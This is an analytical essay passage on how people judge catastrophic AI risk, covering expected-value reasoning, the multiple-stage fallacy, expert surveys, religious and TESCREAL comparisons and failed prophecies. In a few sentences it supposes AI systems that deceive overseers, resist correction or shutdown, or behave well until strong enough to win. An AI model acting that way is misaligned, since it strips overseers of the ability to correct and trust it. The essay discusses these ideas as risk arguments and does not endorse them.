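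Some analysts use stories deliberately. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) includes hypothetical stories to help readers picture how each kind of disaster might unfold. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that people can't estimate the probability of a harm no one has thought of, so someone has to invent scenarios. They propose keeping that work separate from estimating likelihood and damage, which they compare to insurance underwriting. The separation is sensible because the details that make a scenario vivid also make it less probable. For example, a leak from a laboratory in Ohio in March is less likely than a leak from some laboratory at some time.

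### Multiplying probability by harm

Expected-value reasoning can draw attention to extreme risks without a story. The expected value of a gamble is its average result over many repetitions. To calculate it, one multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the products. The table shows the expected deaths from two imaginary hazards, with two estimates for the second.

| Hazard | Chance each year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths each year |
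|---|---|---|---|
| Regional disaster | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Human extinction, higher estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 8 billion | 80,000 |
| Human extinction, lower estimate | 1 in 10 million | 8 billion | 800 |

On the higher estimate, extinction has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in a century, yet it accounts for eighty times as many expected deaths as the regional disaster. On the lower estimate, the regional disaster accounts for more. Expected deaths from the two hazards are equal when the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 8 million.

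Nobody can measure chances this small. A disaster with a one-in-ten yearly chance strikes about ten times a century, so people can soon spot a bad estimate by checking it against the historical record. They can't use the record to tell a chance of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million when the event has never happened and would leave nobody to record it, so the whole ranking depends on a guess.

The break-even probability also depends on whether one counts the people who would never be born. Counting them makes extinction a far greater loss, so the break-even probability falls well below 1 in 8 million. A donor also needs to know how much their money would reduce each risk. A sea wall might halve the expected deaths from floods, while there may be no known way to halve the risk of extinction.

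Expected-value reasoning matters for people who think catastrophe is unlikely but still make it their top priority. People such as Hubinger, who do not consider the risk remote, hardly need it.

Expected-value reasoning leads to absurdity when taken to an extreme. Suppose a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill a trillion people unless you give him your wallet. If you think his story is too unlikely to be worth the wallet, he can name a larger number. Yudkowsky called this problem "Pascal's mugging". *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) credits the existential-risk community with popularising and addressing it. The paper then considers the speculative risk that a theory underlying quantum theory might give machine learning major advantages. Deciding whether this risk deserves attention requires guessing whether such a theory exists, whether it would help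 computers and whether physicists will find it within fifty years.

A further difficulty is that the argument behind an estimate may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examines the risks of particle-physics experiments, asks analysts to allow for errors in theory, model and calculation. The correction is a short sum:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

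Suppose physicists calculate a 1 in a billion chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the danger is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. But the same correction can lower an alarming estimate. If an argument for a 50 per cent risk has an even chance of being unsound, and the risk is 1 per cent if it is unsound, the total is about 25 per cent.

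Psychologists can be wrong when they say that people overestimate rare events. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that some of these biases appear only because the psychologists use a "thin-tailed" model, in which extreme cases are vanishingly rare. Human height is thin-tailed, since no adult is ten times as tall as another. Deaths from epidemics are fat-tailed, since one outbreak can kill more people than hundreds of others together, and some of the early COVID-19 warnings relied on this point. Someone who worries about epidemics may therefore be prudent, even if a thin-tailed model makes the worry look irrational.

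### The habits of engineers and investors

Venture capitalists routinely work with fat-tailed returns, in which a few extreme outcomes can determine the total. A fund that puts $1 million into each of 100 companies can lose everything on 90 of them, get its money back on nine and still quadruple its capital if the last one returns $400 million. An investor who rejected every company likely to fail would have rejected that one too. Engineers who work on large systems also learn to take rare events seriously. On a service that handles a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-million fault occurs about a thousand times a day, and engineers commonly rank faults by multiplying likelihood by severity.

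Investors and engineers are used to taking unlikely outcomes seriously at work, which may explain why "it probably won't happen" fails to reassure them about catastrophes. This is plausible, but the surveys of founders and technology workers did not test whether they carry the habit over from their work. Neither job gives them practice in estimating the risk of extinction. An investor can lose only what she put in, and after a hundred bets she has some idea of how good her guesses are. An engineer can check her estimates against logs. With extinction, the loss has no limit and there is no second trial.

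### Survivalists and their risk factors

The survivalists Osnos met reason this way. Justin Kan, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, told him that a friend at a hedge fund had called after the 2016 election. As Osnos recounted it on Fresh Air, the friend said that if Trump turned out to be a fascist dictator, a home overseas would have a very high expected value. The friend was describing the home's value in that one scenario and left out how likely the scenario was, which expected value also depends on.

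Another of Osnos's sources, the head of a large technology company, said that food supplies depend on satellite positioning, logistics and weather forecasts, that these generally depend on the internet, and that the internet depends on the system that manages domain names. *Silicon Valley's Survivalists* (Wellmon, 2017) quotes his advice to go "risk factor by risk factor" and ask how likely each one is to break within a decade, or how likely it is that nothing breaks in fifty years.

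The second question makes trouble seem nearly certain. If ten independent systems each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, the chance that at least one fails within fifty years is over 99 per cent. But most failures get repaired. In the executive's own example, an attack in October 2016 disrupted the internet in North America and Western Europe, and engineers restored service the same day. To argue that a failure would lead to collapse, he would also have to assume that repairs fail, substitutes run out and neighbours turn on each other, and each added assumption makes that outcome less likely.

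People outside technology also reason this way. Before the year 2000, Wellmon's wife's grandfather stocked his Alabama basement with tuna, Twinkies and batteries because he expected computers to misread the date, the electric grid to fail and civilisation to collapse.

The precaution costs the rich a smaller share of their wealth than it costs other people. Osnos spent a night in a former missile silo in Kansas where a developer had sold underground apartments for about $3 million each, or 0.3 per cent of a billion-dollar fortune. If a billionaire would give up the whole fortune to survive, and the shelter works, the purchase is worthwhile at any chance of collapse above about 1 in 300. Buying a bunker is therefore weaker evidence that the owner expects a collapse than the price suggests.

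Such a calculation covers only the buyer and his guests. The shelter does nothing to make a collapse less likely, whereas people who work on AI safety are trying to lower a risk to everyone. Wellmon's complaint is about this kind of self-protection. He writes that the survivalists promise a future that "they have no intention of sharing".

### Long chains of hypotheticals

Like the executive's chain from food to domain names, many arguments about AI depend on every step being right. *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a strong emphasis on long chains of abstract reasoning in parts of the alignment community. The paper's own objection is to an assumption it attributes to much alignment thinking, that rational agents would converge on a single set of beliefs and values under ideal conditions.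 A simpler objection to long chains is that each uncertain step makes the conclusion less likely. If an argument needs ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 per cent.

Yudkowsky replied that this method can make almost anything look improbable, and called it the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, or less than 2 per cent overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's reasoning implied a 25 per cent chance, but prediction markets put it at about 75 per cent, and Trump won the nomination.

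The first error, in the passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is to forget that each probability must assume that all the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that the market price implied about an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention. Such figures sound rash to anyone who has read about overconfidence, so a careful forecaster is tempted to lower each estimate slightly, and the small reductions multiply.

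The reply has some force for AI. A system able to deceive its overseers would probably also be good at avoiding shutdown, so the second step adds less doubt than it seems to. There may also be several routes to the same disaster, so refuting one would not rule out the others. But this defence is just as easy to abuse, because people can add routes to raise the estimate as easily as they can add steps to lower it. Ten independent routes, each given a 10 per cent chance, produce a combined chance of about 65 per cent.

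Optimists also rely on chains of premises. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Pessimistic conclusions had 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones had 5.47. The difference is statistically reliable but small, so rejecting arguments only because they have many premises would discredit both sides.

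How an argument's premises fit together matters more than how many there are. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun, an optimist, gave three parallel arguments for his conclusion. One was that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI as a filter blocks spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, gave a single nested argument that permanent control of AI is impossible, so one false step would weaken his case more than LeCun's. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues found that, across all the paired arguments about existential risk, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements concerned causes or forecasts and only 11 per cent concerned values. They analysed what the guests said and make no claim about why they said it.

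Another reply is that abstract argument is unavoidable here. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that nobody should test the extinction hypothesis by experiment unless they are already confident that it is false, so researchers must rely partly on theory. This is a good reason to do theory, but it doesn't make any particular theory more likely to be true. Researchers can still test individual steps in an argument, such as whether a model resists correction in a controlled setting, and the argument becomes more credible as more of its steps pass.

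### Testing the fiction explanation on experts

If fear of AI came mainly from films, we would expect the most worried experts to be those who know AI risk only from films. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides an indirect test. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

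In Field's survey, 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Far fewer knew about instrumental convergence, one of the ideas behind that concern, which predicts that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field writes in the summary that 21 per cent had heard of it. In the detailed results, however, 21 per cent knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

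The least concerned respondents knew the safety concepts least. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the concern came from fiction. One sceptical respondent said the top misconception about AI risk was that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Field suspects that cartoonish versions of the argument put experts off. But he did not ask what respondents read or watched, so he can't rule out that fiction first drew the worried ones to the technical literature.

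Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But knowledge and concern may be correlated because people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject. Joining a safety fellowship could also produce both, since fellows pick up its vocabulary and opinions together. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A group that far from the rest can create a correlation in the whole sample even if knowledge and concern are unrelated among everyone else.

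The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at -0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name, since 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI.

Field ran one experiment to test whether reading about risks changes people's views. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, then asked for their views again. Their opinions hardly changed. This is some evidence against the idea that experts are calm only out of ignorance, but reading an excerpt for five minutes is very different from reading about the subject for years, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

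The headline figure may also reflect who chose to reply. Nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not answer, and he concedes that those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. In the same sample, 43 per cent thought the risks generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The figure therefore does not mean that 78 per cent of experts expect a catastrophe. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with the standard concepts of machine learning, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to attribute their alarm to ignorance of engineering.

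## Whether fear of catastrophe works like religious belief

Critics often describe the fear of AI as a technical version of the belief that the world will end, which people held long before there were films about machines. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein finds deities, moral codes and threats of damnation in the technology world. Thiel is openly religious in his lectures on the Antichrist, but most people who warn about AI are not.

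The best-known scholarly comparisons mostly argue that fear of catastrophe resembles religion and descends from it. Neither point would tell us much about whether the fear is reasonable. It would matter much more if people held the fear on faith, whatever the evidence.

### Salvation by machine

The religion scholar Robert Geraci developed the comparison in a book, *Apocalyptic AI*, and an article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, both published in 2010. He uses "Apocalyptic AI" for a kind of popular science written mainly by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both predicted that machines would soon surpass human intelligence, and that people would copy their minds into machines and live forever as software.

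Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation, describe a world where good people suffer. They promise that God will soon defeat evil and found a perfect kingdom, where the saved will live for ever in glorified bodies, and that nothing can alter this plan. Geraci finds a similar pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil. In their account, people suffer because their bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Evolution takes God's place and leads inevitably to a virtual paradise. Even the dead return, as simulations so detailed that Moravec and Kurzweil count them as the same people. Kurzweil acknowledged the religious element himself, calling the work a "spiritual quest" and writing of the need for a new religion.

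Geraci also claims that these hopes result from the apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture. His main evidence, apart from the parallels, is a comparison with Japan. Shinto priests there performed rites when factories introduced their first robots, and popular books on Japanese robotics don't describe escaping the body. This fits his theory, but Japan differs from the United States in many other ways, and Geraci asks for considerably more data. He also concedes that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity. In AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, he admits that a scholar of religion may see religion everywhere, though he doesn't think he is far wrong about AI.

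The books' influence on professionals around 2010 is hard to judge. In a survey Geraci ran, 30 per cent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of them. But when he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed such claims.

A more basic problem with using Geraci against today's warnings is that Geraci was writing about hope. Moravec, for example, expected antisocial software to sell poorly and companies to stop making it. The table compares the two patterns Geraci describes with a typical warning about AI.

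| | Ancient apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil | Warning of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it comes | Soon | Soon | Often soon |
| What causes it | God | Evolution and technical progress | AI systems that people build and cannot control |
| Whether people can prevent it | No | No | Yes, by stopping or by solving alignment |
| What follows | A perfect kingdom | A paradise of uploaded minds | Extinction or lasting ruin |

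The warning has the urgency and scale of an apocalypse, but it lacks the fixed plan and the happy ending. Geraci treats that ending as central, describing both ancient and technological apocalypticism as faith that people will soon pass into a perfect new world.

### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres try to explain the hope and the fear together. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements and beliefs. The definitions below mostly follow *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* by Ozy Brennan, a critic of the term.

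| Letters | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example with much longer lives or new senses |
| E | Extropianism | Humanity should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" minds |
| S | Singularitarianism | Humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future |
| C | Cosmism | In its modern form, nearly the same as extropianism |
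| R | Rationalism | The community around LessWrong, which tries to improve reasoning and decisions |
| EA | Effective altruism | The movement to do the most good with given resources |
| L | Longtermism | Effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

Gebru and Torres set out their full argument in a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces on the website of Gebru's research institute. As summarised by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, it runs roughly as follows:

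1. Twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, first developed transhumanism.
2. The other ideologies have close ties to transhumanism, and their present-day communities overlap.
3. They share an eschatology, meaning a doctrine about the ultimate fate of humanity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) will solve all our problems if it has the right values, and otherwise the default outcome is doom.
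4. The discriminatory attitudes of the early eugenicists persist in these communities, for example in a preoccupation with IQ.
5. Billionaires who hold these ideologies, or share their vision of the future, have given tens of billions of dollars to the bundle.
6. The ideologies therefore drive the race to build AGI, even though many people who work on it do not hold them.

Gebru and Torres conclude that engineers should build systems with well-defined uses, because nobody can design adequate tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. They add that talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they release harmful products. The point about testing does not depend on any view about eugenics.

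The step from the fifth premise to the sixth is the weakest. Investors with no interest in the fate of humanity would also pay for a machine that could do most kinds of work. To show that ideology drives the race, Gebru and Torres would need to show that important companies or investors would have stayed out without it. That may be true of the early years, since OpenAI and Anthropic both began with stated worries about AI safety. It is harder to believe today, when there is so much money to be made.

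In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres calls the TESCREAL bundle a "secular religion" and compares the quarrel between those who want to speed AI up and those who want to stop it to a family dispute. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres had already traced both camps to common origins. Andreessen had "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym* defends the term with an invented conversation in which one view is that a superintelligence should let people upload their minds and live forever, while a man called Bill says it doesn't matter whether humanity survives even in digital form. Both views assume that superintelligence will shape the future, though they disagree about who should inherit it.

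### Replies to the argument

Brennan thinks the label does capture some shared beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen believes that delaying it leads to deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

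But people who argue in the same terms may not share a creed. An effective altruist may fear AI without wanting to live forever or settle space, and the effective altruists who answered AE Studio's survey rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. Torres's comparison with a family allows for such disagreements, but it makes the theory less informative. If the bundle can lead one person to build AGI and another to demand a ban, it doesn't explain why either made that choice.

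Ideas with a shared origin do not necessarily serve the same aims either. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, but a doctor who calculates a correlation today is not pursuing eugenics. The history is still a good reason to look for inherited prejudice, and Gebru and Torres do so, quoting objectionable statements by prominent figures. These statements are evidence about the people who made them, but not about whether anyone can control a superhuman machine.

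The critics' outlook also has religious roots. In passages that Brennan quotes, Torres writes that at the current rate of technological development a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if", and calls for humility and "attunement to nature". An unfriendly reader could see biblical themes here: a fall through pride, a coming judgment and a return to the garden. SSRC's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), by a scholar of religion, argues that Torres was drawn out of conservative Christianity, and later into opposing AI, by much the same attraction that AI's salesmen now try to exploit. The scholar uses "secular religion" as a guide to where to look, not as a "gotcha". If religious roots discredited an idea, they would discredit Torres's warnings as well as Yudkowsky's.

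Brennan also argues that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. People who think AI might cause extinction within thirty years worry about AI, those who don't think so worry more about the climate, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This is true of someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, but less true of someone who puts it at one in a million and makes it a priority only because they count future people.

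Researchers still build on the TESCREAL argument. In *Whose Safety* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro use it to explain why AI-safety research neglects racism. The paper reports a language model's classification of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total, but only eight of its 2,182 papers mentioned race. Silva and Oduro attribute this neglect to the field's intellectual roots.

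The classification probably produced part of this result. The model had to put each paper into a single class, and its instructions listed discrimination under ethics, so a paper about a racist algorithm normally wouldn't count as safety research. The paper also reports that only 3 of 254 papers about race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, which is harder to explain by the classification. That figure shows a real divide between two research communities, but it doesn't show that eugenics caused the divide, which could also have come from ordinary specialisation.

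### What Americans believe about the end of the world

Geraci, Gebru and Torres work mainly from texts. For *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) instead asked people what they believed. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, and then a main survey of 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They registered their hypotheses before the main survey.

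Nearly a third of the American sample expected the world to end within their lifetime. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explains that by the end of the world some people mean human extinction, some the destruction of the planet, and others the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, perhaps into a utopia, so the figure does not show that a third of Americans expect everyone to die.

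The psychologists built a 25-item questionnaire measuring five dimensions of end-of-world belief. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including AI). Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), the extreme actions included spending 10 per cent of national income, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

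| Dimension | What it measures | What a high score went with |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Seeing risks as more severe; more support for extreme action |
| Human causation | Whether people will bring it about | Seeing risks as more severe |
| Divine causation | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Less support for extreme action |
| Personal control | How much influence a person feels over it | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |
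| Emotional valence | Whether the end will be good (high) or bad (low) | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |

UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* also links the belief that humans will cause the end of the world to support for extreme action. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*, Billet says that people who think the end is near "care deeply", and the findings contradict the common assumption that they stop caring about the future. Reluctance to act was associated with belief in a divine cause, not with belief in a near end.

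People who thought the end of the world would be good were more supportive of drastic measures to prevent disasters, and Billet and colleagues could not explain why. The result held after they accounted for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. The list of measures may be part of the reason, because someone who would overthrow the government to deal with a pandemic may welcome upheaval for its own sake.

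Together, the five dimensions explained about 15 per cent of the differences in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16 per cent of the differences in how much risk they would tolerate. These effects are substantial for a survey of attitudes, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. Political conservatism explained less than 6 per cent of the differences in end-of-world belief. StudyFinds contrasts this with the other two figures, but they aren't comparable because they concern different outcomes.

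Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that the links held after the researchers controlled for neuroticism and conservatism. But a single survey cannot show whether, for example, a person takes nuclear war seriously because he expects the end of the world, or expects the end of the world because he has read about nuclear weapons. The researchers did not test the link with risk among Canadians.

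### What follows for technologists

Billet and colleagues did not study technologists as a group, and people who fear AI would be unusual in their sample. The nonreligious participants thought the end of the world was further off than the religious ones did, and they didn't expect any good to come of it. They believed about as strongly as everyone else that humans would cause it. A secular engineer who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years shares the nonreligious participants' outlook, but on a timeline more typical of evangelicals.

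Using the table to predict that such an engineer sees AI as a grave risk and supports drastic action is nearly circular, since he expects the end because of what he thinks about AI. The questionnaire also doesn't measure whether an expectation is reasoned, so a physicist who has spent years studying nuclear arsenals could get the same score as a man who expects nuclear war because of a dream.

The survey does weaken one form of the religious comparison, the claim that people who predict doom wait for it passively. Believers who leave the end of the world to God are less willing to support prevention, but people who warn about AI blame human decisions and usually want those decisions changed.

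In the survey, people who felt they could influence the end of the world, or who expected good to come of it, tolerated more risk. The same may be true of AI executives who believe their own companies can steer humanity to a better world. Jaiswal notes that some prominent figures warn of extinction and still consider the potential benefits worth the risk. However, nobody seems to have given AI executives the questionnaire, and pressure from shareholders may also affect how much risk they accept.

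### The flood that did not come

If people's fear of AI is a kind of faith, it should survive failed predictions. The standard source for the idea that faith does so is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, which critics often cite against people who predict AI doom.

The book is about Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed beings from space wrote messages through her hand. They told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Neither came. Early that morning, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, believers who had avoided publicity then eagerly sought it. The psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief against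 the evidence, which the believers supposedly relieved by winning converts.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's main followers, announced the flood to editors and publishers in August 1954, and a magazine printed his letter. Before the predicted date of the flood, Martin said that her job until then was to gather recruits. The psychologists also applied a double standard. When Martin spent over an hour explaining her ideas to a cemetery salesman in early December, they treated the conversation as part of a period of little recruitment. But when she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant on 18 December, after a first rescue had failed to arrive, they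 presented it as evidence of new zeal.

The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failed prophecy, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. He then told Laughead he was losing his faith, and Laughead replied that he himself had given up everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his own doubts had vanished. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the reprieve only after that. Riecken, who co-wrote the book, therefore helped bring about its most famous moment. Another observer faked messages from space to impress a member of the group.

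The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up. She later taught new followers under another name, and she didn't defend the prediction in any of the 24 volumes of her teachings.

Kelly's evidence about the researchers' conduct is stronger than his evidence about what the believers privately thought. Martin may have left the flood out of her teachings because she was embarrassed. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted, and he accepts that members held on to the new message for up to several days. Martin and the Laugheads also went on believing in messages from space, the outlook that had produced the prediction, after they dropped the prediction itself.

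Other cases also count against the book's general lesson. Kelly cites studies in which a Pentecostal group did not seek converts after a failed apocalypse, a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less. The religion scholar J. Gordon Melton had argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* that such groups usually survive. But Kelly finds that, of Melton's five examples, two collapsed at once, one lost many members and the fate of another is impossible to verify. Surviving groups are also easier to find and study than those that have disappeared, which makes survival look more common than it is.

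A LessWrong reader of Kelly's paper *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay about how groups behave had relied on the 1956 book the paper criticizes. The reader also noted the irony that, on Kelly's account, the psychologists themselves made a bold prediction, saw it fail, bent the evidence and sought converts.

Critics can therefore no longer cite Martin's group as proof that failed predictions make believers more fervent. People who still worry about AI after a forecast fails may be stubborn, or they may have reasons that did not depend on the predicted date.

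### How to test the comparison

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) suggests looking at how people behave. In an international Ipsos poll from May 2012, 8 per cent of people said the apocalypse would come that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have made sure to visit their loved ones or taken out large loans that they would never have to repay. The essay suggests that some people may enjoy predictions of climate breakdown in the same way, but that climate scientists do not, since they gather evidence differently.

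Behaviour shows whether people mean what they say, but sincere people can still be badly wrong. Laughead lost his job over his belief in a flood that never came. A better test is to ask people, before the evidence comes in, what would change their minds, and then check whether their minds change. Climate scientists do this routinely by publishing a range for how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles and revising it as measurements accumulate. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, judging both the mildest and the most extreme outcomes less probable.

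The test also has to cover the evidence for a belief, because a clear prediction is not enough. Martin named a day, and on Kelly's account she gave up the prophecy when it failed, so by that standard she did better than many professional forecasters. But unlike a climate scientist's evidence, hers came from messages that nobody else could check.

Warnings about AI are fairly open to testing. Outsiders can check whether a model deceives its testers or resists correction. Most of the basic disagreements that Koçak and colleagues found were about causes or forecasts, which evidence can help settle.

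The warnings are harder to test where they predict that a dangerous system will behave well until it is strong enough to win. If bad behaviour confirms this theory but good behaviour doesn't weaken it, no ordinary observation can count against it. The theory could still be true, because a clever enough system might behave that way. But someone who holds it should be able to name stronger evidence that would reassure him. For example, one team could secretly train goals into a series of increasingly capable models, and another team could try to find those goals by examining the models' inner workings. If the second team kept succeeding and his estimate of the risk never moved, the comparison with religion would begin to fit him. The same goes for a sceptic who says that AI is nowhere near human intelligence and won't name any achievement that would change his mind.

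Forecasts given as probabilities are harder to test than Martin's, but each year without a catastrophe is still evidence against the higher ones. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe every year and another gives 0.1 per cent, and a reader at first thinks each equally likely to be right. After one year without a catastrophe, the reader should give the first forecaster about a 44 per cent chance of being right, falling to about 25 per cent after five years and 10 per cent after ten. A forecaster who still says 20 per cent after ten years may have a good explanation, such as that AI systems have become far more capable, but it will be more convincing if he said beforehand that this would matter.

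## How blocked status can turn into hostility to institutions

Some people, such as Andreessen, are hostile to institutions but don't fear AI. A common explanation for hostility like his is blocked status: people who expect honour or advancement and don't get it turn against whoever they think withheld it.

### From expectation to hostility

In this explanation, someone comes to expect a reward, often because a school or a government has promised it to people who work hard. When the reward doesn't come, he blames an institution and then wants to punish or replace it.

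The process can stop at any step. An engineer might graduate near the top of his class and end up driving a taxi, while a minister's nephew gets the job he wanted. If he never expected much, he may not mind much. If he thinks he did badly in the interview, he will be angry with himself. Even if he blames the ministry, he may emigrate or vote for the opposition and do nothing more. So finding that a man is both disappointed and hostile isn't enough to show that his disappointment led to his hostility.

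Social scientists call the feeling behind the first two steps relative deprivation, the sense of having less than one had come to expect or than comparable people have. A well-paid surgeon who watches a rival become head of department may feel it much more than a farm labourer who has always been poor. Relative deprivation theory therefore predicts that many rebels will be ambitious people whose way up is blocked, and that the poorest will often stay quiet.

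### Engineers in violent Islamist groups

The best-known study of relative deprivation among technically trained people is about terrorism. In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009), Gambetta and Hertog compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 284 whose education they had information on, 69 per cent had gone to university, compared with about 12 per cent of young people in Arab countries at the time. They identified the subject studied by 178 people, and 78 of them (44 per cent) had studied engineering. Engineers made up about 18 per cent of male students in the countries concerned, so a proportional share of the 178 would have been about 32. An engineer was roughly three and a half times as likely as another graduate to appear on the list.

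A second list covered 265 people, nearly all living in Western countries, who had carried out or plotted attacks in the West. Far fewer of them had any higher education, but 13 of the 22 whose subject the researchers could find had studied engineering.

Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that terrorist groups chose recruits for their technical skills, so they rejected the obvious explanation that groups recruit engineers to make bombs. Most attacks used simple technology, and a few specialists usually made the bombs. Many engineers in Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, held management posts with no technical duties. Groups with few educated members, such as the IRA, were also very destructive.

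The article does contain one piece of evidence on the other side. According to a British intelligence dossier it quotes, extremist recruiters on campuses looked for people with engineering and computing degrees. Gambetta and Hertog think the recruiters wanted a certain type of mind, but recruiters looking for skills could have done the same.

They also considered whether a few early members, who happened to be engineers, had brought in their classmates. That could explain a single group, but it is a poor explanation for the same pattern across groups that developed independently, in North Africa, South East Asia, the Palestinian territories and the international jihadist networks.

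### Deprivation and mindset

Gambetta and Hertog's explanation has two parts, and the first is relative deprivation. In the Middle East and North Africa, engineering was among the most selective subjects, and "engineer" was a title of honour. Governments told engineering students that they would modernise their countries. Economic development then faltered in the 1970s, and the oil price collapsed after 1982, around the time many of the militants were at university. Corrupt officials controlled many of the remaining jobs. Harsh repression also closed off peaceful ways to object, which Gambetta and Hertog regard as crucial to the turn to violence.

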